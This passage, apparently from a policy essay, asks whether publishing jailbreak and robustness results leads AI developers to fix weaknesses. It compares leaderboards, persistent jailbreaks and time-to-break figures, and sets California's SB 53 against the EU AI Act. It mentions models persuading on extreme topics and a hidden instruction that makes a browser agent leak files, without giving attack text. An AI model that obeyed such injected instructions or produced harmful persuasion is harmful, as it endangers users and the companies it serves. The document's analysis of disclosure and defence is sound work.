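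The leaderboard can't have led to the best safeguards, because they existed before it did. Timm and colleagues trace them to more than a year of work, including filters that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and the layered defences OpenAI added to ChatGPT Agent that July. The leaderboard could only have affected what the other developers did afterwards.

Grok later improved on a different leaderboard, F5's index, where Grok 4.5 had the lowest score in August 2026 and Grok 4.7 ranked third by November. The company may have been reacting to FAR.AI's findings, F5's findings, or pressure from customers, or it may have planned the work long before. F5's scores can also jump from month to month for reasons F5 doesn't explain. FAR.AI could provide better evidence by running its original attacks on Grok 4.7, along with some new ones.

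*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a 2025 update from FAR.AI, offers more direct testimony. It states that FAR.AI's testing of GPT-5 and the disclosure of a test of harmful persuasion led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. FAR.AI was in a position to know, but it had an interest in showing that its work mattered. The update doesn't separate what FAR.AI told the companies privately from what it published, so a private report might have had the same effect.

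*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused to argue for harmful positions, which reversed the progress in Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted such persuasion less than 10% of the time. All three companies could read the earlier persuasion results, so publishing them was evidently not enough to keep the problem fixed.

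Other developers left well-known weaknesses in place. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Landymore's *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* describes Ben-Gurion University research in which easy techniques still worked on leading chatbots months after their discovery.

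Engineering effort may explain more of the difference in how well models resist attacks than publicity does. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* reported that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, while others' took about five hours. Access to information can't account for this tenfold difference, because every developer could read the same published research.

An operator could run an experiment to measure how publication affects repairs. Suppose it finds 40 weaknesses of similar severity and reports all of them privately to the developers. It then publishes a redacted account of 20, chosen at random, and waits 90 days before publishing the rest. If developers fix 14 of the 20 published weaknesses and 8 of the 20 private ones, the repair rates are 70% and 40%. Even if publication had no effect, a gap at least this wide would occur about 11% of the time, so operators would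 probably have to pool their findings to get a clear answer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect reports of jailbreaks and publish how long each developer took to fix them. These records would make this experiment much easier, and would be useful even if nobody ran it. Outsiders now usually see two model versions and a score for each, with no record of when the developer learned of the problem or what it changed.

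### What the law requires in December 2026

Developers are now legally required to report some of what they used to report by choice. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

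| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of such models that sign the safety and security chapter |
| Public | A risk framework, and a report with each new model that summarises catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | A summary of training data, but no security results | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
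| Regulators only | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Test results and technical documentation on request, and serious incidents | Full framework and model reports |
| Comparable robustness score | Not required | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 requires developers to publish more than the EU rules do. A large developer must publish its report by the time it releases a new frontier model, so the delays of 2025 would now risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which helps to satisfy one of Grossman and Milgrom's assumptions, that disclosures are truthful.

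The developer still chooses the attacks, the attempt budget and the judge. It could probably meet the duty with a short summary concluding that its safeguards held up well. Two companies could both comply without giving buyers a way to compare their models. The computing threshold creates another gap, because a developer that trains a capable model efficiently enough can stay below it.

The EU requires more testing but makes less of it public. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The Commission's AI Office can see the results, ask for more, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By comparing reports, the office could notice that one developer's tests were much weaker than another's, but it has no duty to tell buyers.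 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

A jailbreak that a researcher finds and reports would usually not count as a serious incident under either law, because it hasn't yet harmed anyone. Both laws also focus on very large risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU code covers mainly weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A hidden instruction that makes a browser agent leak one company's files is a far smaller risk than these, so a company choosing a browser agent still depends mostly on voluntary reports and independent tests.

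Legislators could name a few common tests and require each developer to publish its score with a fixed number of attempts, or to state that it hadn't run the test. This wouldn't force anyone to reveal an attack. In the earlier example, where half the developers have no result, buyers could then tell an untested model from one with a hidden failure, and the score below which developers stay silent would fall from about 52 to 20. Some developers might avoid testing so that they had nothing to report, but an independent operator could run the test for them.
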